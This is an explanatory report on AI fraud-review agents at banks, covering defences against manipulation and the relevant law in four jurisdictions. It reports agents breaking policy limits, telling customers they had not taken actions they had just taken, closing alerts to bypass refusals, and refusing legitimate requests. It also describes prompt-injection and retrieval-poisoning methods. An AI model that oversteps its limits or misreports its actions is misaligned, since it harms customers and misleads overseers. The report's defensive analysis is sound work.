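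A fraudster sees little more than whether the money arrives. He may also lose a stolen card or a mule account if an attempt fails, whereas a competitor could try again. But each competitor could plant text in only one place and had only one turn per attempt. A real criminal can write in the payment reference today, send a document tomorrow and phone the bank next week.

Newer models are more resistant to manipulation, but some much more than others. In the July 2026 results that Schneier discusses, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases when given 15 attempts. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 43.9% for Luna, a less capable version of GPT-5.6. A bank that chooses a smaller model to save money might get an agent that is much easier to manipulate.

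The same model can also be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted programming environment, but when it operated a computer screen, the attack success rate reached 57.1% after 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 has since resisted every attack in 129 tests of agents that use a web browser. That result comes from Anthropic's report on its own model and covers Anthropic's software, so it doesn't show how the model would perform when a bank connects it to case files and payment tools.

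### Separating data from instructions

The most direct defence is to mark text from outside the bank so that the model treats it as data rather than instructions. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Developers also train models to ignore instructions in such text, and add filters that remove suspicious passages before the model sees them. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but the model still reads any of the attacker's text that the filters miss.

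Filters can look better in tests than they are. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, one filter stopped every fixed attack on a simulated banking agent. The benchmark also rewrites attacks to get past each defence, as a criminal would. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily defeated other defences that had reported attack success rates of zero. The bank in Blue41's test also had filters, but the planted text looked like ordinary transaction data.

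A filter that checks each message separately can also miss an attack spread over several. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) compared detectors on conversations with agents and found that those checking one message at a time reduced successful attacks by 15%, while one that examined the whole sequence reduced them by 92%. The test favoured the second approach because it used attacks deliberately spread over several turns, but a fraud case that builds up over a week of chats and calls has much the same structure.

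### Passing on facts instead of text

A bank can also keep the raw text away from the component that makes the decision. One model reads the customer's chat and fills in a form by choosing from fixed answers. For example, the form could record whether the customer mentions a call from the bank (yes, no or unclear) and what the payment is for (rent, building work, a purchase or something else). The component that makes the decision receives only the completed form. Injected instructions cannot reach it because an answer such as "yes" or "rent" cannot contain a command.

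A false answer on the form can still mislead the agent. The attacker may manipulate the model that fills in the form, or the customer may repeat a lie that a scammer taught her. The form also omits anything its designers did not expect. In the case of the $4,800 transfer, the best clue was a message about moving money to a "safe account". If the form had no question about calls from the bank, the agent would never receive that clue.

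The bank can reduce the risk further by withholding text the agent doesn't need, as Blue41 recommends. An agent checking whether a customer has paid the same person before needs the account number and the dates, but not the payment references.

### Checking the story against the bank's records

Lies require a different defence, which is to check claims from customers and documents against records that a criminal cannot easily change. If someone writes that $4,800 is the second payment to a builder, ordinary software can look for the first. It can also check whether other customers have reported the builder's account and, if the account is at the same bank, how old it is. This works against both false evidence and injected instructions, because a persuasive message does not change the payment history.

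The main weakness of checking a payment against the bank's records is that many honest payments have no history. Somebody paying a solicitor for the first time has no earlier payment to point to, so the bank may have to phone the solicitor on a number it finds independently. A thief can also change the records before he uses them. If he replaced the customer's phone number yesterday, calling the new number today won't verify the payment, so the bank should rely on details older than the suspicious activity.

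Past cases need similar care. The bank can wait until victims have had time to report a fraud before it uses a payment as an example of a legitimate one, and it can exclude cases that the agent closed without a person's review. The search method also affects the risk of poisoning. Gabani cites an experiment by Scott Thornton on a collection of computer security posts. One kind of poisoning attack succeeded 38% of the time when the system searched by similarity of meaning, but never when the search also matched exact words. An attacker who knew about the combined search might design a text to match on both meaning and exact words.

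### Keeping untrusted text away from the power to release

If the model that reads a customer's messages has no tool for releasing payments, an injected instruction cannot make it release one directly. The instruction can still distort the summary or recommendation the model passes on, so the bank also needs to control what the next component may do with that information, including through the policy gate.

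PYMNTS describes FIDES, a Microsoft method that controls the flow of information through an agent. Such systems generally track which information came from an untrusted source and use fixed rules to limit the actions it can influence. This is stronger than asking a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, because the restriction does not depend on the model's judgement. But a fraud agent is useful largely because it can read untrusted text, such as customers' messages. If the bank blocks every action that a customer's message has influenced, a person will have to decide most of the cases in which the agent could help.

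A bank could let messages increase the agent's suspicion but never reduce it, so that a message could extend a hold but not lead to a release. This would stop a criminal from talking the agent into releasing a payment, but it would also make it easier to get an innocent person's account restricted. The agent also could no longer use a customer's explanation to end a wrongful hold.

A more promising rule is to let a message prompt a check but not settle the case. When a customer writes that a payment is her rent, the agent looks for similar payments to the same account in earlier months. If it finds them, those payments justify the release. If she has just moved house and there are none, a person should look at the case. An attacker can still influence which records the agent checks, so the bank should require some checks in every case, such as whether other customers have reported the payee.

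### Limiting attempts

With five attempts instead of 50, the chance of at least one success falls from 22% to about 2.5% at the competition's lowest rate, and from 99% to about 36% at its highest. A limit is therefore much more useful when the agent is already hard to manipulate. The bank should also record its refusals, so that if a customer retries the same payment with a different reference, the agent sees the earlier decision instead of starting a new investigation.

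The limit works only if the bank recognises that the attempts are connected. A criminal with ten accounts and five attempts on each has 50 attempts again. The bank can count attempts by payee and device as well as by customer, but a large group of criminals will have many of each. A strict limit can also catch an honest customer who keeps trying to pay her rent, so when a customer reaches it, the bank should send the case to a person rather than restrict the account automatically.

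It is unclear how well these defences would work together. Gabani found that research on language models in fraud work usually omits tests against an attacker, and found no published test that combined several kinds of attack on a complete fraud-review process. The survey proposes such a test, which would include prompt injection and poisoned records and let attackers adapt over repeated rounds. A bank running it should also have some attackers try to get an innocent customer's account restricted, because an agent that refuses every suspicious payment could pass the rest of the test and still be tricked into restricting that account.

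## What do laws and supervisors require?

A bank owes its customers the same legal duties whether an employee or an AI agent makes the decision. If a customer disputes a card payment and the agent misfiles her message, the bank still has to answer her on time. Most of these duties come from payment, consumer and data-protection laws that do not mention AI agents.

Supervisors have also published guidance on good practice for AI. A court or an authority can penalise a bank for breaching a statute or regulation, but departing from guidance is not in itself illegal. The rules on delays, refunds and secrecy are mostly binding, while almost everything authorities have written specifically about agents is guidance.

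### Governing the system

From 2011 until 17 April 2026, US banks managed their statistical models under guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation then replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

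The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. A fraud score fits this definition, but a fixed rule, such as declining a first purchase above $500 at night, does not. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies called "novel and rapidly evolving". For the held $4,800 transfer, the guidance would therefore cover the score that triggered the hold but not the agent that proposed to lift it. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the score, and the agencies promised not to criticise a bank for failing to comply.

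Banks still have to control the systems that the guidance leaves out. According to a passage quoted in *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, a blog post by the software supplier Cutover, they should use their own risk management and governance practices to decide on suitable controls. An opinion column in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that this leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about agents on their own. Feedzai wrongly wrote in August that US supervisors "already treat an agent as a model under SR 11-7", four months after they had withdrawn SR 11-7 and excluded agents from its replacement.

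The OCC addressed agents directly on 4 November, in the examiners' framework that uses the term "super intelligence". The framework has 16 components under six headings, which it calls pillars. Applied to an agent that reviews held payments, they raise these questions:

- Purpose: which payments may the agent release, and which systems may it read?
- Risk: what happens to the customer if it is wrong, and can the bank reverse the action?
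- Control: what prevents an unauthorised release?
- Oversight: who monitors the agent, and who answers for it?
- Resilience: can the bank contain a failure and keep reviewing payments?
- Assurance: what evidence shows that the controls still work?

The framework also sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), sets them out in full.

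| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own, with high impact and little chance of reversal | Payment agents, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly under human monitoring, or strongly influences a decision | Agent-initiated messages to customers, deciding money-laundering alerts |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve, with reversible results | Summarising documents for credit memos |
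| 4, low | Takes no direct action and has no customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

The OCC lists releasing fraud holds among the most critical uses, but gives no such example for placing a hold or restricting an account. An agent that restricts accounts on its own would still seem to belong in the top tier, because the effect on the customer can be severe and hard to reverse. Deciding money-laundering alerts is a second-tier example, but an agent whose decisions also lift holds would belong in the top tier.

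None of this creates a new requirement. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and plans to update it.

Examiners' power to demand changes has also narrowed. Their main tool short of a formal order is a "matter requiring attention", a finding that the bank must address. Crowell & Moring explain that under standards in effect since 2 November, the OCC can issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. An examiner could therefore issue one if an agent caused the bank to miss a legal deadline, but not merely because the agent released holds with little supervision,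 contrary to the framework.

Banks should still expect questions about AI from their supervisors. Tolomia (2026), relaying a Reuters report, wrote that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather information. Examiners are likely to ask whether an agent stayed within its approved purpose. Under the framework, they may treat activity outside that purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. An example would be an agent that closed an alert to get around a refusal to release a payment. Greenberg Traurig notes that a bank generally remains accountable for an agent it buys from a supplier, even when the supplier built it on another company's model.

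The European Union's AI Act is binding, but most of its strict duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. According to Feedzai, under the European Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, the exception applies when fraud detection is the system's primary purpose, and a group of agents is assessed as a whole. An agent that reviews payments for fraud should qualify, and it does not evaluate creditworthiness anyway. The exception would be harder to justify for a system that also lowers customers' overdraft limits.

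The exemption applies only to the credit category, so a bank that compares customers' faces to find mule accounts still has to check the Act's separate rules on biometrics. If an agent talks to customers, the bank must also make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the technology around the agent. It makes a bank's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. The bank must test its systems, manage its technology suppliers and plan how to leave a supplier that supports an important function. DORA has no special category for AI, although Feedzai wrote that the law treats fraud-detection AI as "critical infrastructure" and model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, as an operational incident. Drift could lead to a reportable incident if it seriously disrupted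 the bank's services, but a slightly less accurate score would not qualify automatically.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies its existing rules, including the binding Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The duty applies both when an agent misses fraud and when it restricts a legitimate customer. A bank that knows its agent regularly freezes innocent customers' wages cannot defend the practice just by pointing to the fraud it prevents.

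British law also makes individuals accountable. A bank must assign responsibilities to named senior managers, and the FCA can take action against a manager if the bank breaks a rule in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. This gives the responsible manager a personal reason to ask what an agent is allowed to do. These rules do not require anyone to approve each hold.

In Singapore, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Under the draft, which covers AI agents, banks should keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the bank relies on it. MAS proposed a 12-month transition period, starting when it issues the final guidelines. MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, but MAS can consider a bank's compliance with them when it assesses the bank's risk.

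### How long may the bank take?

When a British customer orders a transfer, her bank normally has to deliver the money by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the bank has been allowed to take until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, but only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and it may delay the payment only as long as it needs to contact her, or a third party such as the police, and decide whether to make the payment.

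If she orders the transfer on a Monday, the bank must have its grounds for delaying it by the end of Tuesday and decide whether to send it by the end of Friday. By the end of Tuesday, it must also tell her about the delay, the reasons and anything she needs to do, unless telling her would be unlawful. It must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes her. An agent that automatically holds every suspicious transfer until Friday would break the rule whenever the bank could have decided on Wednesday. The power also does not apply to a suspected mule, because the bank then suspects the customer herself.

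EU law currently gives banks less time to hold a payment. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), an ordinary electronic transfer in euros must arrive by the end of the next business day. An instant transfer in euros must arrive within ten seconds. A bank with good grounds can refuse a payment, but it has no general right to delay one for four days. An agent would therefore have to investigate an instant transfer within those ten seconds or after the bank has refused it.

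US federal law sets no fixed time limit on fraud holds for outgoing consumer transfers. The limit comes mainly from the account agreement, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes a bank liable for damages if it fails to make a properly ordered transfer on time under the account's terms. A bank that wants its agent to hold transfers for two days therefore needs account terms that allow it.

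Deposits fall under a different rule, Regulation CC, which requires US banks to make deposited money available within set periods. A bill introduced in June but not yet enacted, the STOP Payments Fraud Act, would lift those limits for cheques and incoming wires when the bank has a reasonable suspicion of fraud, according to Mondaq's *Proposed House Bill Aims To Expand Holds For Suspected Fraudulent Checks*. The bill leaves the maximum length of a hold to regulators. It would require objective signs of fraud in the specific transaction, so an agent that held a wire because of the type of customer would break the rule.

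The strictest US deadlines begin after the customer complains. Regulation E, the binding rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts, gives the bank 10 business days (20 for new accounts) to investigate an alleged error, such as a debit card payment the customer did not make. The bank can take up to 45 days from receiving the complaint if it credits the customer's account in the meantime, as America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E* explains. The limit is 90 days in some cases, including many debit card purchases.

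Examiners have found banks that investigated for more than 10 business days without giving provisional credit, or that left out the interest, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*. An agent that handles disputes could repeat such a mistake for every customer, but ordinary software can calculate the dates and interest instead.

The bank can meet these deadlines only if it recognises the complaint. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* says that a customer who only asks whether a payment has gone through ("Did $640 go out last night?"), without asserting an error, does not trigger the procedure. A message such as "I never bought anything for $640" triggers it. An agent that reads chats can help by noticing such a message in an unrelated conversation. If it files the message as a general enquiry, the 10 days pass without an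 investigation.

In Singapore, the police can impose the longest restriction. Under the Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, an officer can order banks to restrict a person's transactions if the officer reasonably believes that the person will otherwise send money to a scammer. The order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, by 30 days each time. It is a last resort for victims who refuse to believe their bank, and they can still ask for money for living expenses. A bank's AI agent could identify such a customer but cannot issue the order.

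Banks may also have to report an agent's own failure by a deadline. Under DORA, a bank must submit a first report of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. US banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious computer-security incident has occurred. If an agent wrongly froze thousands of accounts, the incident could fall under either rule, depending on its cause and its effect on services.

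### Does the customer get an explanation and a human review?

US customers have no general federal right to have a person review an automated account freeze. Regulation E offers more limited protection, requiring the bank to report the result of an error investigation within three business days of finishing it. If the bank finds no error, it must explain its finding in writing and tell the customer that she can request the documents it used, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*. These documents could include a payment record or a chat that the agent misread, so she may be able to spot the mistake.

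The ban on unfair practices protects customers more broadly. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. A freeze that leaves an honest customer without her wages for weeks can easily meet the first two conditions. The bank would then have to show that the freeze's benefits justified the harm, which is difficult if a quick check or a smaller hold would have prevented the same fraud. The 2022 orders against Bank of America and Wells Fargo show that regulators can apply existing consumer law to automated freezes.

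An agent's statements to customers can also break the law. If it promises that a hold will end in 24 hours when the hold has no end date, the statement may be deceptive. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC specifically warns in its framework about invented statements on account status and bank policies.

European customers have stronger rights on paper. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the customer, if the customer has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the customer can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

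Freezing a salary account probably has a significant effect and holding a small purchase for ten minutes probably does not, but there is no exact line between them. A bank also cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee give the final approval. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. An agent's proposals could similarly count as automated decisions if an analyst accepts them all without checking them.

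The right to an explanation mainly comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that a bare formula is not enough, because the person must be able to understand how her data led to the result. A fluent explanation written by the agent may also fall short if it does not describe how the agent actually decided. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only for high-risk systems, and the fraud exemption keeps most of these agents out of that category.

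In July 2027, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will add a more explicit rule. Banks will be able to use AI in customer checks, but a decision to refuse or end a customer relationship will need "meaningful human intervention". The customer will also be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion. The rule applies more clearly to closing an account than to placing a temporary hold on it.

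The United Kingdom relaxed its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the main data-protection changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A bank can now let software make most significant decisions alone, provided the bank tells the customer about the decision and lets her respond, have a person intervene and contest the result. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information, remain more restricted. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it.

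The same Act created a simplified legal ground for processing personal data, called a recognised legitimate interest, which covers preventing and detecting crime. But a bank may not rely on this ground, even partly, for significant decisions that software makes alone. A bank that wants an agent to restrict accounts without approval must use another ground, such as an ordinary legitimate interest, which requires the bank to weigh its own interest against the customer's.

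### Who pays for the fraud?

In the United States, who bears the loss depends mainly on who made the payment. If a thief used the customer's debit card for the $640 purchase, Regulation E generally limits her loss to $50 if she reports the theft of the card within two business days of learning about it. The limit is higher if she reports it later. If she made the $4,800 transfer herself because a scammer deceived her, Regulation E normally gives her no refund. However, the CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised if the scammer tricked her into revealing her login details and then made the transfer himself. An agent's case notes should therefore record who entered the payment.

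Businesses have less protection than consumers. For commercial payments and wires, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even without having authorised it, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*.

The United Kingdom makes banks refund many victims who were tricked into paying. Since October 2024, consumers, very small businesses and small charities have been able to claim up to £85,000 for a domestic bank transfer. The sending bank must normally pay within five business days, but can take up to 35 if it pauses to gather information. The bank that received the money then repays the sending bank half. The sending bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. It can do neither if the customer's vulnerability affected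 her ability to protect herself.

These rules change what a bank gains from a hold. In the earlier example, a bank that had to refund a £2,000 scam payment in full and counted only its own money would hold the payment if the probability of fraud exceeded 0.25%. In Britain the receiving bank pays half the refund, so the sending bank's threshold is roughly 0.5%. An American bank that owes no refund loses nothing directly, so by the same calculation it would never hold the payment. Most banks care about their customers for other reasons, but a bank that trains or rewards its agent on the bank's own losses would build this difference into the agent.

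In most of the EU, scam victims are in a position closer to that of American victims. Banks must refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day, unless they suspect the customer of fraud and report this to the authorities. Customers generally get no refund for payments they made themselves. The Payment Services Regulation will change part of this. Under the deal that the European Parliament and the member states reached in November 2025, a bank will have to refund a customer who paid a criminal posing as the bank, if she reports the fraud to the police and her bank. The regulation includes a transition period after adoption, so PSD2 still applies for now. The new rule should protect victims like our customer, who believed that her bank's security team had phoned her.

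Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers phishing, in which a criminal uses a fake message or website to obtain a customer's login details. The bank bears the loss if it failed in a listed duty, such as sending alerts in real time. If a large part of a big account balance is leaving quickly, another duty requires the bank to either block the payment until the customer confirms it, or notify the customer and hold the payment for at least 24 hours. An agent that released such a payment early could leave the bank with the whole loss. The framework does not cover payments that a victim knowingly made to a scammer.

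### Keeping suspicion reports secret

Banks must report suspected crime to the authorities without letting the suspect know. A US bank usually has 30 days from detecting the relevant facts to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. Federal law forbids the bank and its staff to tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report, or to reveal information that would show it exists. The United Kingdom, the EU and Singapore have similar prohibitions, often called tipping-off rules.

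Agents can break these rules in new ways. For example, one agent might draft a report on a suspected mule account while another answers customers' questions from the same case file. If the account holder asks why her card has stopped working, the second agent might mention the report in trying to help. A safer design prevents the customer-facing agent from seeing the report or knowing that it exists, since an instruction not to disclose it may fail when a customer presses for an answer. Greenberg Traurig list sensitive information in prompts and logs among the risks in the OCC's framework, and a supplier's logs could also contain the text of a report.

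Secrecy rules limit what a bank can tell a customer, but they rarely justify giving no explanation. The US rule protects a suspicious activity report and anything that would reveal it, but the underlying transactions are not themselves secret. A bank can usually tell a customer that it has restricted her account and which documents she should send. It must be careful to use the same wording whether or not it has filed a report, because a customer could otherwise infer from a change in wording that one exists.

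British law can also prolong a restriction. A bank that suspects it would be handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to a payment, and must generally wait up to seven working days for an answer. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait another 31 days unless consent arrives sooner, and a court can extend this. The customer may hear almost nothing during that time. If an agent releases the money because the customer sent a convincing explanation, the bank could be committing an offence.

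### Must a named person approve every freeze in the United States?

Feedzai says US regulators require banks to record the "named human" behind every account freeze and every suspicion report, but it cites no rule. The claim appears to be wrong as a general statement of federal law. The model guidance excludes agents, and the OCC's framework creates no requirements. Regulation E requires an investigation and a result but does not specify who must decide.

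The rules on money laundering come closest to requiring a bank to name the person responsible for a decision. A bank must appoint someone to run its compliance programme from day to day, and the federal examiners' manual describes a final decision maker for suspicious activity reports, who can be an individual or a committee. But on the report form, the bank gives a contact office rather than the name of the person who decided. In October 2025, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau and the banking regulators confirmed that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a report.

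A bank may still have good reason to record the name of the person who reviewed an agent's action. If it tells examiners that its agent is safe because an analyst reviews every freeze, it may need to prove that the reviews happened. Crowell & Moring recommend keeping records of approvals and interventions for this purpose. An enforcement order against a particular bank could also require more. Naming a human reviewer is a sensible control, but suppliers are wrong to present it as a universal legal requirement.

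The table lists the main time limits and review rights for the actions an agent might take or prepare. "Significant" has the same meaning as in data-protection law, and the review rights in the rows that use the word apply when software decides alone.

| Action | Jurisdiction | Time limit | Right to human review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold an outgoing transfer | United States | No fixed federal limit for consumer transfers; the account terms apply | No general right |
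| Hold an outgoing transfer | United Kingdom | End of the fourth business day after the order, if the conditions are met | Yes, if the effect is significant |
| Hold or refuse an outgoing transfer in euros | European Union | Next business day; ten seconds for instant transfers | Usually, if the effect is significant |
| Hold a deposited cheque or incoming wire | United States | Set periods under Regulation CC | No general right |
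| Hold a payment that rapidly drains a large account | Singapore | At least 24 hours, or until the bank verifies it | No general right |
| Restrict an account | United States | No fixed federal limit; the ban on unfair practices applies | No general right |
| Restrict an account | United Kingdom | No general fixed limit; seven working days, then 31 days, where the bank awaits consent | Yes, if the effect is significant |
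| Restrict an account | European Union | No general fixed limit; a blocked card must work again once the reason has ended | Usually, if the effect is significant |
| Restrict a scam victim's accounts by police order | Singapore | 30 days, with up to five extensions | A police officer decides, and the victim can appeal to the Commissioner of Police |
| Reject a claim about an unauthorised payment | United States | 10 business days, or usually 45 days with provisional credit | No general right, but written findings and access to documents |
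| Refuse a refund to a scam victim | United Kingdom | Five business days, or up to 35 with pauses | Yes, if the effect is significant; she can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service |

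## Which actions may the agent take alone?

Few laws specify which fraud decisions an agent may make without a person, so a bank has to set most of the limits itself. The simplest way is to write them into the prompt, the instructions the agent receives with every case, for example "Never release a payment above $250". This reduces mistakes, but the agent can still break the rule because nothing outside the model enforces it.

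### Why an instruction is not a limit

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 with requests designed to make it break the rules of a written policy, such as a maximum amount for a transfer. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out a forbidden action in over 98% of these cases. With the policy, it still did so in 13% to 15%, and it refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Every forbidden action used a tool that the agent was allowed to use for other purposes, so a list of permitted tools would have stopped none of them.

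Agents also break written rules when nobody is attacking them. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated bank whose tools could hold transactions, block cards and refund payments, and carried out every request the agent made. The customers were ordinary people, some of them impatient. Four mid-sized open models, with the bank's manual in their prompts, broke its rules in 9.6% of cases. They reliably followed steps in the right order, such as checking a customer's identity first, but were bad at dates. One rule barred refunds of unauthorised payments after 13 months, and the models handled only 69% of the cases about unauthorised payments correctly. Stronger models may handle dates better, and Huyut had switched off the models' extended reasoning.

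A second model can check the first, but it may make the same mistakes. When Huyut had another copy of the same model review every action, violations fell to 6.4%. The reviewer did not change how often the agent broke a rule about a 14-day deadline, probably because it miscounted the days too. Ordinary software can count days, compare amounts and add up earlier refunds without error, so a bank should use it for every rule that can be written in code.

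The agent may also lack the facts it needs to apply a rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents received general rules but not all the facts about the people and records involved. The rules cut violations in risky cases from 95% to 41%. Similarly, a bank can instruct a fraud agent to take special care with vulnerable customers, but the instruction achieves little if the agent never opens the system that lists them.

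Instructions are still useful because they reduce the number of bad requests. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls them "Pretty Please" policies, which guide a model without guaranteeing what it does. To guarantee that the agent stays within its limits, the bank needs software that enforces them regardless of the model's arguments and that the model cannot change.

### How a policy gate handles one request

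Suppose the bank's software put a four-hour hold on our customer's $4,800 transfer at three in the afternoon. By half past six no analyst has opened the case, and the agent requests an extension until three the next afternoon. The policy gate, which sits between the agent and the payment system, makes six checks:

1. **Identity.** Which agent is making the request? The gate reads this from the agent's login credential, since the agent could write any name in the request itself.
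2. **Case.** Does this agent have an open alert for this payment? This check would stop an agent from blocking the wrong Maria Lopez's card, provided the alert lists the right one.
3. **Action type.** What would the request change, and is it complete? The gate refuses any hold without an end time. If closing an alert would lift a hold, the gate treats the closure as a release.
4. **Amount.** How large is the payment? The gate gets the figure from the payment system and ignores the agent's version.
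5. **Current state.** Is the transfer still on hold, and has the customer confirmed or cancelled it since the agent last looked?
6. **Remaining allowance.** How long has the payment already been on hold, and how many extensions have the bank's agents made this hour?

This bank lets its agent extend a hold to a total of 24 hours, so the gate allows the request. If the agent had asked to release the payment, the gate would have sent the request to an analyst. If the agent had left out the hold's end time, the gate would have rejected the request and given the reason so that the agent could try again.

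The gate then sends the change to the payment system, reads back the new end time and records the request, the checks and the result. It should perform the fifth check and the change as a single operation, because otherwise the customer could cancel the transfer after the check but before the change.

Reading back the result protects the bank when the agent misreports what it did. In 26% of the violations that Huyut found, the agent told the customer that it had not taken an action it had just taken. An analyst who read only the conversation would have thought the agent had correctly refused. The bank should therefore take the facts in case notes and customer messages from the gate's record.

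Checking a request's details matters as much as checking which tool it uses. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount. If the gate approves the tool by name alone, the agent can still pay anyone. *AgentCap* (2026) also checks where the details came from, and rejects a recipient that appears only in a document the agent has read. A fraud team could apply the same rule to payment numbers. If a customer's message contains the number of somebody else's held payment, the gate should refuse to release that payment because the number is not in the alert.

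A gate with loose rules gives little protection. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a public test in which people could win part of a $5,000 bounty by talking an agent into unauthorised actions. They succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a similar group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The checks took a median of 53 milliseconds, which is negligible for a transfer already on hold.

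Gates can also be wrong. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four gates to a simulated airline customer-service agent. The share of tasks the agent completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, because a refusal often gave it a chance to choose a permitted action. One gate accounted for almost all of the gain and was right in all 161 of its refusals, but another was right in only 5% of its refusals. At a bank, a gate that inaccurate could keep hundreds of legitimate payments on hold while its many refusals made it look effective, so somebody has to review samples of them.

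Reddy and colleagues also let a request through if the gate crashed. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but a bank should send the request to a person instead.

A gate can ensure that the agent releases only small payments, but even a perfect gate does not detect fraud, so the agent can still release fraudulent ones.

### A published design for a fraud agent

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such rules for a bank's fraud agent. The researchers work for SuperAgentX AI, which develops AI agents. The agent in their example may analyse a transaction, calculate its risk, place a temporary hold, notify the fraud team and open an incident, provided that the risk is high and the bank has validated the transaction data. If the agent asks to reject a transaction or block an account, the gate suspends the request until a fraud officer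 approves it.

The example does not mention releasing a payment. By default, the architecture's gate blocks any action that no policy allows, so this agent can stop a payment but cannot release it. The paper has a similar example from the gas industry, in which an agent may stop a transfer of liquefied gas when it detects a leak but needs a supervisor's approval to restart the transfer.

This is a design, and the paper reports no trial at a bank. The software that applies the rules made the expected decision in all nine basic tests and in 94.1% of 1,400 scenarios from banking and six other fields. These results suggest that the approach can work technically, but the tests did not measure fraud losses or wrongful holds.

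The example also needs more limits before a bank could use it. The "temporary" hold has no maximum length and the agent has no hourly cap on holds, so it could hold every high-risk payment at the bank for a month without breaking a rule. The example allows a hold only when the risk is high, but it also lets the agent calculate the risk and does not specify whether the gate uses that calculation. If the gate does, the agent can meet the condition by rating the payment as high risk. The bank should use its existing fraud score for this check or have separate software calculate the risk.

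### Should an agent be able to hold but not release?

The rule in this design is common, and the main argument for it is strong. A bank can end a hold but usually cannot recover a stolen transfer. Criminals also have much less reason to manipulate an agent that cannot release payments. They might still persuade it not to place a hold, but they cannot make it undo one that the fraud score has already triggered. A faulty agent therefore adds little to the bank's fraud losses.

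The argument leaves out the harm that remains after a hold ends, such as a late fee for rent. The rule also removes much of the benefit of having an agent. In the earlier example of one million payments, the bank's whole saving came from an agent that ended wrongful holds quickly. An agent that cannot release payments would produce the same saving only if it helped analysts end the holds just as quickly.

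It could even slow them down. Suppose the fraud score triggers holds on 100 payments an hour and the analysts can review 110. If the agent then finds and holds another 20 related payments an hour, the team receives 120, ten more than it can handle. The backlog grows by 80 payments in an eight-hour day and reaches 800 after ten working days, which is more than seven hours' work for the whole team. If the mix is the same as in the earlier example, almost 700 of those payments are legitimate.

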